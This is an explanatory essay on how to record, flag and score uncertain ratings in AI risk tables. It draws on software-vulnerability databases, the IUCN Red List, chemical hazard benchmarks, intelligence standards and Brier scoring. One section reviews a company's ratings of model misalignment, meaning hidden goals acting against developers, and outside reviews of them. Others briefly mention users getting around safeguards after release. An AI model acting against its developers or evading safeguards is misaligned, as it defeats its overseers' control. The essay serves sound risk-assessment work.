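Among the 100 largest companies, the entry for discrimination in "highly vulnerable" sectors is 0%*. The estimate for the 1,000 largest, which draws on more companies, is 14%*. Without the asterisk, a reader might conclude from the first figure that companies in those sectors never mention discrimination.

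### Harm to AI systems

In the MIT-led study, experts could answer "don't know" when they rated how vulnerable each group was to a risk and how responsible that group was for addressing it. Saeri and colleagues describe no such option for severity, so an expert who knew a subject well but couldn't judge how bad the harm would be had no obvious way to record that.

A "don't know" answer was not enough for "AI welfare", the risk concerning the treatment of AI systems that might be sentient, because none of the rubric's ten columns covered harm to them. Experts had instructions to use the column for human and civil rights and adjust it where appropriate, but they found this difficult.

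Their comments show why the ratings are hard to interpret. One expert was more than 99.999% sure that there is no risk, but thought that if AI systems could suffer, people might instantly cause far more suffering than all factory farming ever has. On the five-level scale, that expert would put almost every point on "negligible". Another expert rated a different event in the same row, expecting most of the harm to come from people who wrongly believe that AI systems can suffer and make bad decisions as a result.

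The researchers left AI welfare out of their main figures, put the data in a supplement, and warned readers not to take the low ratings as a judgement that the risk is unimportant. That was good practice, but they still included AI welfare in their headline finding that all 24 risks kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with safeguards. Anyone who repeats that finding is relying partly on ratings that the researchers didn't trust enough to put in their main figures.

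The company study, published by the same group in October 2026, compares the risks that companies acknowledge with the experts' ratings. It too leaves AI welfare out of those comparisons, which is correct, but it attributes the omission to "data-quality issues". A reader might guess that too few experts had answered, but 48 said they knew about AI welfare and only 34 about environmental harm, which was included. Writing "the scale had no column for harm to AI systems" would take only a few more words and would show the next researcher what to fix.

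The company study also has a measured zero for AI welfare, because none of the 200 companies mentioned it. The estimate for the 1,000 largest companies is 0%, with a 95% interval that reaches 2.7%. The same risk is therefore correctly recorded as zero in one table and as missing in another.

### "Not Scheduled"

When there are thousands of flags, they can pile up faster than people can resolve them. This happened with the US National Vulnerability Database, which lists publicly known software flaws. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs it, used to try to analyse every flaw and add details such as a severity score and the products affected. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST analysed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, more than in any earlier year, but couldn't clear its backlog.

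NIST (2026) therefore announced that from 15 April it would prioritize certain flaws, such as those that attackers are known to be using and those in critical software. The rest stay in the database with the status "Not Scheduled". NIST gave the backlog from before March 2026 the same status.

The announcement also labels these flaws "lowest priority", while accepting that some may significantly affect the systems they are in. That label sounds like a judgment about the flaw, unlike "Not scheduled", which describes NIST's workload. Harold Booth of NIST goes further in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026), saying that the agency wants to focus on "the ones that are important, not the ones that are unimportant". This has some basis, since a flaw in little-used software is unlikely to cause widespread damage, but it could still be the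 most important flaw of the year for a hospital that runs that software. Users can email NIST to ask for an analysis, but this helps only if they already suspect that a flaw matters.

The "Not Scheduled" status also covers cases that call for different responses. NIST's *Vulnerability Status* explains that a flaw may have this status because it is outside the database's scope, or because NIST hasn't prioritised it "due to resource or other concerns". In the feed that other software reads, the same status appears as "Deferred", which suggests an analysis is coming.

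Relabelling items can make a backlog look smaller even though no one has analysed them. According to jericho.blog's *NVD Gives Up* (2026), the number of flaws awaiting analysis fell from over 32,000 to just over 3,000, apparently because NIST had moved the others to "Not Scheduled".

*Two Months In* (Bos, 2026) counted 13,441 flaws published in the two months after the change. NIST had not scheduled 5,099 of them (38%) for analysis, and had selected another 1,583 but not yet analysed them. Bos's firm sells a replacement for the missing data, so it stands to gain if the gap looks large. Many unscheduled flaws still have a severity score, because the organisation that registers a flaw often supplies one. In August, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reported that NIST was asking for ideas on adapting the database to AI-powered research into software flaws.

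### What other software does with a missing score

Most security teams see these flaws through other tools, which vary widely in how they treat a missing score. GitLab's *Vulnerability severity levels* ranks "unknown" last of six levels, below "info", which covers notes that may not involve a weakness, so a developer who works down the list will reach the unknown flaws last. Yet GitLab gives "unknown" to every result from fuzz testing (feeding a program unexpected input to make it fail), and tells users to review those results by hand in case attackers could exploit them.

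Dependency-Track, a tool that checks software components for known flaws, scores a project by adding 10 points for each critical flaw, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 1 for low and 5 for "unassigned", meaning the flaw has no rating. A project with two high flaws and ten unassigned ones scores 60, the same as a project with twelve high flaws, so the total doesn't show that 50 of the 60 points come from unrated flaws. The score would be 20 if all ten turned out to be low and 110 if they were all critical.

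A bug report at Red Hat describes a third treatment. One of the company's security products included flaws of unknown severity in its total but not in its counts by severity, so the numbers didn't match. When a flaw has no standard score, the security company Arctic Wolf assigns one based on its own view of the threat, according to its *Risk score calculation*. That judgement may be well informed, but customers need to see which scores came from it.

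An AI risk table has the same problem once someone copies it into a spreadsheet or a dashboard. Whoever publishes a flag should also specify how other software must sort and count it.

### Species, chemicals and software flaws

The Red List, the best-known international list of species at risk of extinction, has two labels for species without a risk rating. "Not Evaluated" means that nobody has assessed the species. NECCA's *IUCN Red List* estimates that over 90% of the more than 2 million described species are in this group. "Data Deficient" means that assessors tried to rate the species but lacked data on its population size or where it lives. *National Red List* notes that such a species may be well studied in other respects, and that Data Deficient is "not a category of threat".

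The guidelines from IUCN (2024), the conservation organisation behind the Red List, reserve the label "Data Deficient" for species that could plausibly be anything from "Critically Endangered" to "Least Concern". If the plausible range is narrower, assessors should choose a category and record the range.

IUCN also shows the missing ratings in its statistics. Suppose a group of 1,000 surviving species has 250 that are threatened and 140 that are Data Deficient. The threatened share is between 25%, if none of the 140 are threatened, and 39%, if all of them are. The usual middle estimate leaves out the 140 and gives 250 out of 860, or 29%. That is probably too low, because most Data Deficient species are at risk of extinction, according to GBIF's *More than half the species in the IUCN Red List's Data Deficient ...* If half of the 140 were threatened, the share would be 32%.

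GreenScreen, a method for comparing the hazards of chemicals, gives each chemical a benchmark from 1 (avoid) to 4 (safest). Clean Production Action (2018) limits how many data gaps a chemical can have and still score well. To reach Benchmark 3, a chemical needs data on at least four of the five most serious hazards to human health, such as cancer. A chemical with too little data even for Benchmark 2 gets a "U", for unspecified.

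Remaining data gaps still affect the result. Pharos' *Overview of GreenScreen Method* explains that its software fills each gap with the highest possible hazard, calculates the lowest benchmark that could result, and marks that benchmark with a subscript. If a chemical is otherwise safe, a gap in the data on nervous system damage can lower it only to Benchmark 2, the result of a high hazard in that category, while a gap in the cancer data could lower it to Benchmark 1.

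CVSS, the standard that produces most severity scores for software flaws, lets people who lack information on certain questions choose "Not Defined", and the formula then substitutes a default answer. Version 4.0 assumes the worst case, that a flaw is already under attack, unless someone has evidence about attacks. Defaults can change between versions. If a team doesn't say how much it needs to keep a system's data confidential, version 3.1 treats the need as medium and version 4.0 treats it as high. Version 4.0 gives different names to scores that include information about attacks and scores that don't, so that readers can see when it is missing.

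GreenScreen seems the best model for AI risk tables because readers get a usable result, can see that missing data affected it, and know that the number of gaps is limited. An agency could copy it by allowing at most one missing-data flag among the eight risks in an Australian assessment, and none for a risk to people's safety.

### When a company discloses nothing

Outsiders who rate AI companies have to decide how to score information that a company hasn't published. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched in 2023, checked companies against 100 indicators and gave one point for each that a company satisfied. A company that published nothing on an indicator got zero for it. That is a fair way to measure transparency, but a zero for unpublished safety tests becomes misleading if someone copies it into a risk table as evidence that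 the company ran no tests.

The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI systems that carry out tasks for their users, instead records that its researchers found no public information. This wording suits a risk table better because it reports the result of the search without making a claim about the company.

The study of 200 companies counts silence as "did not acknowledge" and includes it in averages, but it also states that outsiders can't tell a company that manages its risks quietly from one that doesn't manage them. Its results support this. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some measure against AI risks but only 68 acknowledged any of the 24 risks, so at least three reported a measure without acknowledging a risk. The researchers also emailed 178 companies to ask for corrections and missing documents, and 16 replied. An agency could do the same with its suppliers before it writes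 "evidence withheld", because that flag implies that the supplier has the evidence.

### Does the gap change the decision?

An agency can often make a decision while a value is still flagged as missing. It calculates the score once with the lowest plausible value and once with the highest, then checks whether both scores lead to the same decision. This method, called *bounding*, works with any rule in which a higher likelihood never lowers the score, including coloured grids and multiplication.

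The agency's fourth risk, an attacker who secretly alters the chatbot, has an impact of 5 and an unknown likelihood, so its score is between 5 and 25. Suppose the agency sends every risk that scores 15 or more to its board.

| Impact | Possible scores if likelihood is unknown | Does the risk go to the board? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–5 | No |
| 2 | 2–10 | No |
| 3 | 3–15 | Only if the likelihood is 5 |
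| 4 | 4–20 | If the likelihood is 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 5–25 | If the likelihood is 3 or more |

Nobody needs to estimate the missing likelihood of a risk with an impact of 1 or 2, because no value would change the decision. The likelihood of the fourth risk could still change it, because the evidence from 60 similar agencies only narrows that risk's range to 10–20, which includes 15.

Missing data may matter for one decision but not for another. In the Australian matrix, a severe harm is rated medium risk if its likelihood is "rare" and high risk otherwise. An agency that can't rate the likelihood still knows that it can't approve the project as low risk. It needs the likelihood only to determine whether a board or senior executive must supervise the project, and not even for that if another of the eight risks is already high.

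Bounding depends on choosing both ends of the range well, and people tend to make ranges too narrow. It is safer to start with the whole scale and remove a level only when someone can name the evidence against it. Bounding also becomes less useful when many gaps add up. The Dependency-Track project with ten unrated flaws could score anywhere from 20 to 110, but it would be odd if all ten were critical. Analysing three of them would probably help more than arguing about the range.

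### Investigate, take precautions or wait

If the two ends of the range lead to different decisions, the agency can gather evidence, take precautions or wait. Comparing the cost of each possible mistake helps it choose. Suppose an attack on the chatbot would cost $10 million, the probability of an attack is between 0.5% and 15%, and a $200,000 safeguard would certainly prevent it.

| Choice | Expected cost at 0.5% | Expected cost at 15% |
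|---|---|---|
| Buy the safeguard | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Do nothing | $50,000 | $1.5 million |

Buying the safeguard wastes at most $150,000, whereas doing nothing could cost $1.3 million more than buying it. If the agency has to decide today, it should probably buy. But if a $20,000 test attack could show which end of the range is closer to the truth, the agency should run the test first. The test would add at most $20,000 to its costs and could save it up to $130,000. While it waits for the result, the agency could block the chatbot's access to identity records.

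Waiting makes sense when a harm is small or easy to undo, and when the agency would notice it. Wrong opening hours meet those conditions, but stolen identities don't, because victims may not find out for years. A decision to wait also needs an end point, such as a date or the first reported attack on a similar chatbot.

### The safety margin in the EU Code

AI companies that sign the EU Code of Practice must add a safety margin when they compare a risk with the limit they have set for it. The margin has to allow for changes in the source of the risk, such as a model becoming more capable after the assessment. It has to cover weaknesses in the assessment, such as tests that don't bring out everything a model can do. It must also allow for safeguards that people may get around.

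Suppose a company decides not to release any model that can complete 50% or more of a set of cyber attack tasks, and its latest model completes 42%. In the past, users have found ways to raise such results by up to 10 percentage points after release. If the company adds a 10-point margin for this, it has to treat the model as if it scored 52%, which is over the limit. It then has to strengthen its safeguards or hold the model back.

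The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't specify its size. The company in this example could choose 5 points and release the model. Regulators should therefore ask for the evidence behind the size of the margin, in this case the record of how far earlier tests fell short. A margin also doesn't help with an empty cell, because there is no estimate to add it to. If the company hasn't tested the model on cyber attacks, it has to use the whole plausible range, and the top of that range will usually be over the limit.

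### Ignored flags and swamped lists

People who dislike flags argue that everyone ignores a flagged risk, and they are partly right. Undark (2016) describes Data Deficient species as in a sort of "conservation purgatory", because biologists know too little to judge what protection they need. One of them, the red-crested tree rat, had been missing for so long that nobody could prove it still existed. After one appeared at the front door of a lodge in Colombia, the species went from Data Deficient to Critically Endangered, though it had presumably been in danger all along.

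But an invented "low" rating wouldn't have protected the tree rat. Flagged risks need a way back into the ranking, and conservationists have begun to build one for species. *Prioritizing the Reassessment of Data-deficient Species on the IUCN Red List*, published in *Conservation Biology*, sets out a way to find the species that probably now have enough data for a proper category. On that list, 14% of species were Data Deficient, but an agency with a dozen flagged risks needs only an owner and a review date for each.

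Treating every unknown as the worst case, however, could swamp the list. This is a danger in software security, where more than 100,000 flaws had been disclosed in 2026 by mid-November, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026). If a security team gave top priority to the 38% that NIST hadn't scheduled, it would have 38,000 urgent flaws and no idea where to start. An AI risk table is much shorter, but if 20 of its 30 rows were unknown and scored 25, a well-documented risk with a score of 16 would come 21st at best. To avoid a score of 25, officials would also be tempted to rate a risk "rare" without evidence.

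The default should depend on the flag. If a supplier withholds evidence, it is reasonable to assume the worst, because the supplier can end that assumption by sharing its records. If no evidence exists, nobody can supply it, so the agency should use the range instead. The agency can also reserve time for flagged risks. If it can investigate ten risks a quarter, it might set aside three places for flagged risks, starting with those that have the highest possible scores, and leave seven for known risks. It would then investigate the attack on the chatbot even though that risk's rank is unknown.

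## Recording and displaying a rating so that others can check it

Readers can check a rating only if they know how it was made. Most of that information won't fit in the table, so each rating needs its own record that the table can link to.

### The record for one cell

The record should give the exact event, the time horizon, the scenario, the anchor and the source of the rating. It should also show who the raters were, how many there were, how much their answers varied, how strong the evidence is, and the dates of the rating and the next review. Here is such a record for dangerous capabilities, the risk with the highest probability of catastrophe in the MIT-led study.

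| Field | Entry | Not in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI systems with dangerous capabilities cause a catastrophe | How much of the probability is for deaths and how much for money or other harms |
| Horizon | September 2025 to September 2030 | – |
| Scenario | No new safeguards specific to AI | How fast AI is assumed to progress |
| Anchor | Level 5: over 1 million deaths, a loss of $100 billion or more, or an equivalent harm | – |
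| Rating | 21.5% | – |
| Source | Expert judgement, in three rounds | – |
| Raters | 120 experts who said they knew the subject | How many of the 120 answered in the last round |
| Spread | 95% interval for the mean: 16.9–26.4% | The individual answers |
| Confidence | The text notes that there are no historical base rates | A confidence rating |
| Date | Last round in November 2025 | – |
| Next review | – | A date, and who is responsible |

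Saeri and colleagues have put their data online, so readers may be able to find the missing details about raters and individual answers there. Readers can also make a rough estimate of the spread from the published interval. Half the width of a 95% interval for a mean is about 1.96 × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the answers and n is the number of raters. Here half the width is 4.75 points and n is 120, so s is about 27 points. Because nobody can answer below 0%, a standard deviation larger than the mean suggests that many experts gave a figure close to zero and some gave a very high one, so few of them may think the probability is near the mean of 21.5%.

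Publishing the method in detail also helps readers find mistakes. For ratings of who is vulnerable to a risk, the paper counts a result as a consensus only if more than 60% of experts chose the median level, but its supplement gives the threshold as 50%. This small discrepancy could change which ratings count as a consensus.

### Why confidence needs its own column

In the UN climate panel's *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) define likelihood as a probability and confidence as a judgement about how well founded a finding is. A finding can therefore have low confidence without being improbable. Report authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then use both to choose a confidence level from "very low" to "very high".

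The guidance also tells authors not to write "about as likely as not", which stands for 33–66%, when they mean that they don't know. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should report those two facts without a probability. They should normally give a probability for an event only when they have high or very high confidence in that probability.

Under these rules, the 21.5% would probably not have appeared, since the experts disagreed sharply and had no base rates. That seems too strict for AI risks, because a government deciding whether to pay for a safeguard needs some idea of the probability. Publishing the number with "limited evidence, low agreement" in the next column would be better.

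Similarly, *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), forbids US intelligence analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Someone who reads "we have low confidence that an attack is very likely" could easily conclude that an attack is unlikely. According to the National Intelligence University, questions from senior readers have shown that such sentences confuse them.

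The two systems also define the same words differently. "Very unlikely" means 0–10% to the climate panel and 5–20% to American intelligence analysts, so a 3% risk fits only the panel's definition. The lowest American band starts at 1%, so that scale has no term for a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe.

### Two risks at 21%

Weapons and cyberattacks had a 21.0% probability of catastrophe in the MIT-led study, almost the same as dangerous capabilities. The evidence is different, though. Saeri and colleagues note that past cybercrime gives experts something to start from, while dangerous capabilities have no such history. (This applies only to part of the first category, which also includes biological weapons.)

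The published intervals don't show this difference. The interval for weapons and cyberattacks is wider, at 15.1–27.5%, mostly because only 84 experts rated that risk. A reader who took a narrow interval as a sign of good evidence would be wrong about which risk has the better evidence.

Two risks with the same probability can call for different decisions when one rating rests on less evidence. Suppose 20 of 100 similar agencies have had a data leak in the past year, and 1 of 5 has had an attacker alter its chatbot. An official rates both risks at 20%. Ten more agencies then report that they had neither problem. The rate for leaks falls to 20 in 110, or 18%, but the rate for altered chatbots falls to 1 in 15, or 7%. It makes sense to spend money on preventing leaks now, and to ask more agencies about altered chatbots before buying an expensive safeguard.

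### Grading where a number comes from

In 1990, the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed NUSAP, a notation that adds a grade for a number's origin. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The assessment is a judgement of how reliable the number is, much like a confidence rating. The pedigree grades how people produced the number, often from 0 to 4 on several criteria. For data quality, for example, a large sample of direct measurements gets a 4, an educated guess gets a 1 and pure speculation gets a 0.

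The notation might look like this for the chatbot's error rate, which came from 6 errors in 2,000 conversations, and for dangerous capabilities. The assessments and pedigree grades are illustrative.

| | Chatbot errors | Dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Numeral | 0.3 | 21.5 |
| Unit | % of conversations | % chance of a catastrophe by September 2030 |
| Spread | 0.1–0.7 | 16.9–26.4 (for the panel's mean) |
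| Assessment | High confidence | Low confidence |
| Pedigree: data | 4 | 1 |
| Pedigree: method | 3 | 3 |
| Pedigree: checked against reality | 2 | 0 |

The separate grades show that the second number is weak because of its data, since the panel's method was fairly good. Averaging them would hide this and treat ordinal grades as quantities. NUSAP still depends on somebody's judgement, but a reader can dispute a "1" for data more easily than a general impression that the number is weak.

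### "Low" and "very low" in Anthropic's reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates several risks from the company's own models in words. One part covers misalignment, where a model acts against its developers' intentions. Its eight main claims include that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low" and that severe, pervasive misalignment nobody has discovered is "very unlikely". The report has a section of definitions, but to check these ratings a reader would still need a probability range and a period for each term. Neither term has a standard meaning that a reader could use instead.

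The "very unlikely" claim shows why such definitions matter. Four lines of evidence support it. The report concludes from two of them that hidden misalignment is "unlikely" and from the other two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Suppose someone starts at 50%, and each line of evidence alone would lower this to 20% for "unlikely" or 40% for "somewhat unlikely". If the four are independent, together they lower the probability to about 3%. If they all depend on the same tests, it may stay near 20%. The overlap could be large, because Anthropic's experience with earlier models probably comes partly from the same kinds of tests as its assessment of the new ones.

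Anthropic's overall rating also changed during 2026. In April, Anthropic rated the risk from its model Claude Mythos Preview "very low", though higher than for earlier models. The summary of a document about two later models first called their alignment risk "low", and readers had no way to tell that this was a mistake until Anthropic (2026) corrected it to "very low" on 25 June to match the main text. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company raised the rating to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

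When it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic said the August change reflected "increased uncertainty" after the incidents. More uncertainty can be a good reason to raise a probability. If a company was sure that a risk was 0.1%, and now sees a 20% chance that it is 2%, its average estimate rises to about 0.5%. But the company might instead have kept the same estimate and become less sure of it. Separate ratings for likelihood and confidence would show which happened. ODNI requires analysts to explain how new information or different reasoning changed a judgement, and AI companies could adopt that rule.

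Outside reviewers have had limited means to check these ratings. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. With that access, reviewers can check whether the argument is consistent and whether the evidence it describes supports the ratings, but they can't check the underlying test results or monitoring logs.

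Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions during the company's checks. METR expects different terms for future reviews because Anthropic has announced wider access for evaluators. In April, Anthropic added another safeguard by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

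Reviewers should keep records too. METR (2026) reviewed part of an earlier Anthropic report and published both the original and updated versions of its review, with an appendix on the differences.

### Matrices, text and better labels

A good record doesn't help readers who misunderstand the table. The Cambridge researchers who tested new labels for the levels on invented flood risks also asked whether a matrix communicates ratings better than a short paragraph.

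In the first experiment, Sutherland and colleagues randomly assigned 1,426 people to a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew towards the high end, or text. The participants answered 18 questions comparing risks on uneven scales. The average scores were 7.6 for the standard matrix, 7.2 for square cells, 7.8 for growing cells and 7.2 for text. Only the matrix with growing cells was significantly better than text, by about half a question.

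The second experiment assigned 1,273 people to 12 combinations of format, labels and key. The key explained the levels and was either separate or built into the matrix or text. These are the average scores out of 18.

| Format | Labels 1–5, separate key | Labels 1–5, built-in key | Labels 1–625, separate key | Labels 1–625, built-in key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix | 7.6 | 7.8 | 10.3 | 10.9 |
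| Matrix with growing cells | 7.4 | 8.4 | 10.1 | 11.1 |
| Text | 7.2 | 7.1 | 10.9 | 9.2 |

The labels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 raised the average from 7.6 to 10.4, an effect size of f = 0.41 (by convention, 0.1 is small and 0.4 is large). The format had an effect of only 0.09. With the new labels and a separate key, text did slightly better than either matrix, so an agency that improves its labels may not need a matrix for one or two risks.

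Some questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, which people could work out more easily from the new labels. Without those questions, the effect was still 0.34. Perhaps because people weren't used to the new labels, they made simple questions, such as what a risk's likelihood was, very slightly harder (f = 0.06).

Even with the best design, people got only about 61% of the comparison questions right. Each display showed just one or two risks, and a matrix may be more useful for comparing thirty. The researchers didn't test colours or ways to show uncertainty, which matter a lot for AI risks. They warn that a label such as 625 could make a rough rating look precise. The labels suit the National Risk Register's fivefold likelihood bands, but they would be misleading on a scale whose levels have no fixed ratio.

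A single point on a matrix is often the wrong way to display a panel's ratings. MIT's *Severity × Likelihood Heatmap* instead shows how the experts in the MIT-led study distributed probability across all five impact levels for each risk, along with their comments.

### Replacing judgement with 64 factors

Building ratings from facts also makes them checkable. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) proposes 64 observable factors for organisations that use AI. An assessor would ask whether anyone has tested the system for bias, how diverse the people it affects are, and how many bias incidents there have been, rather than how likely a biased decision is. Other factors include how sensitive the data are and how much the organisation depends on a supplier.

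One rule of thumb is to start each rating at 1 and add one level for every relevant factor. If a system has many users and holds data that are both very sensitive and very valuable, three factors apply, so the impact of a leak is rated at least 1 + 3 = 4.

An auditor can check much of this, for example by confirming that a test report exists or counting the incidents in a log. If two officials disagree about a rating, they can find the factor that caused the disagreement. Both tasks are harder when the table gives only a "4" with no explanation.

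Assessors must still judge which factors are relevant and whether each one is present, such as whether 50,000 users counts as "many". The choice of factors also affects the weighting. Sensitive data and valuable data count separately, although they often go together, and merging them would lower the rating from 4 to 3. Every factor adds one level by default, so a complicated data system counts as much as a history of leaks. The scale reaches its top after four factors, so a fifth makes no difference. Murphy and Matthews accept that some judgement is unavoidable. They let assessors adjust the weights and say that ratings should ideally rely mainly on expertise.

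The rule also needs an instruction for factors that nobody has measured. If officials count only what they can document, an agency that doesn't log its security incidents gets a lower likelihood rating than one that does.

Murphy and Matthews suggest this formula for the final score, with each input rated from 1 to 5:

risk score = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness / 5)

Besides multiplying ranks, the formula gives a score of zero whenever controls are rated 5, even for a likely catastrophe. Few safeguards work every time, so a top rating for controls shouldn't remove the risk entirely.

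Murphy and Matthews acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that the 64 factors lead to better decisions or fewer incidents. This would be hard to test with their ratings alone, because a likelihood of "4" has no stated probability or deadline to check against what happens.

### Scoring ratings after the event

A probability with a clear event and a deadline can be tested. ODNI asks analysts to be clear about the likelihood, timing and nature of an event partly so that people can assess their accuracy later. The usual measure is the Brier score:

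Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the rater gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose two officials rated four events in December 2026, all with a deadline of 31 December 2027.

| Event | Official A | Official B | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An audit finds bias in the chatbot | 70% | 90% | Yes |
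| More than 1,000 people miss a payment because of a wrong answer | 20% | 10% | No |
| The chatbot is offline for more than 24 hours | 40% | 10% | Yes |
| A user sees someone else's conversation | 10% | 10% | No |

Official A's squared errors are 0.09, 0.04, 0.36 and 0.01, which average 0.125. Official B's are 0.01, 0.01, 0.81 and 0.01, which average 0.21. B was closer on the first two events but scored worse overall because of one confident mistake. If the chatbot had stayed online, B would have scored better, with an average of 0.01 against A's 0.075. Four events are far too few to choose between them, so an agency should collect scores over several years and many risks.

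The record has to specify in advance who will decide whether each event happened and what evidence they will use. If the record has only a level, such as 31–60%, someone can score its midpoint, but this loses any more precise estimate the rater had.

Rare catastrophes are much harder to score. Suppose you think two forecasters are equally likely to be right about dangerous capabilities. One gives a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by September 2030, and the other gives 1%. If no catastrophe occurs by then, the second has the better Brier score, but the first also gave that outcome a 78.5% chance. Your confidence in the second forecaster should therefore rise only from 50% to about 56% (0.99 / (0.99 + 0.785)). Combining all 24 risks in the study would help less than it seems to, because the risks overlap.

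Some of the anchors would be difficult to judge even in 2030. For example, nobody could tell after five years whether an "authoritarian lock-in" is permanent. Raters could add dated probabilities for smaller events that might come first, such as an AI-enabled attack that costs one company more than $1 billion by the end of 2027. A very bad score on those forecasts would be a reason to trust a rater's estimate for a catastrophe less, though a good score wouldn't prove that the estimate is right.
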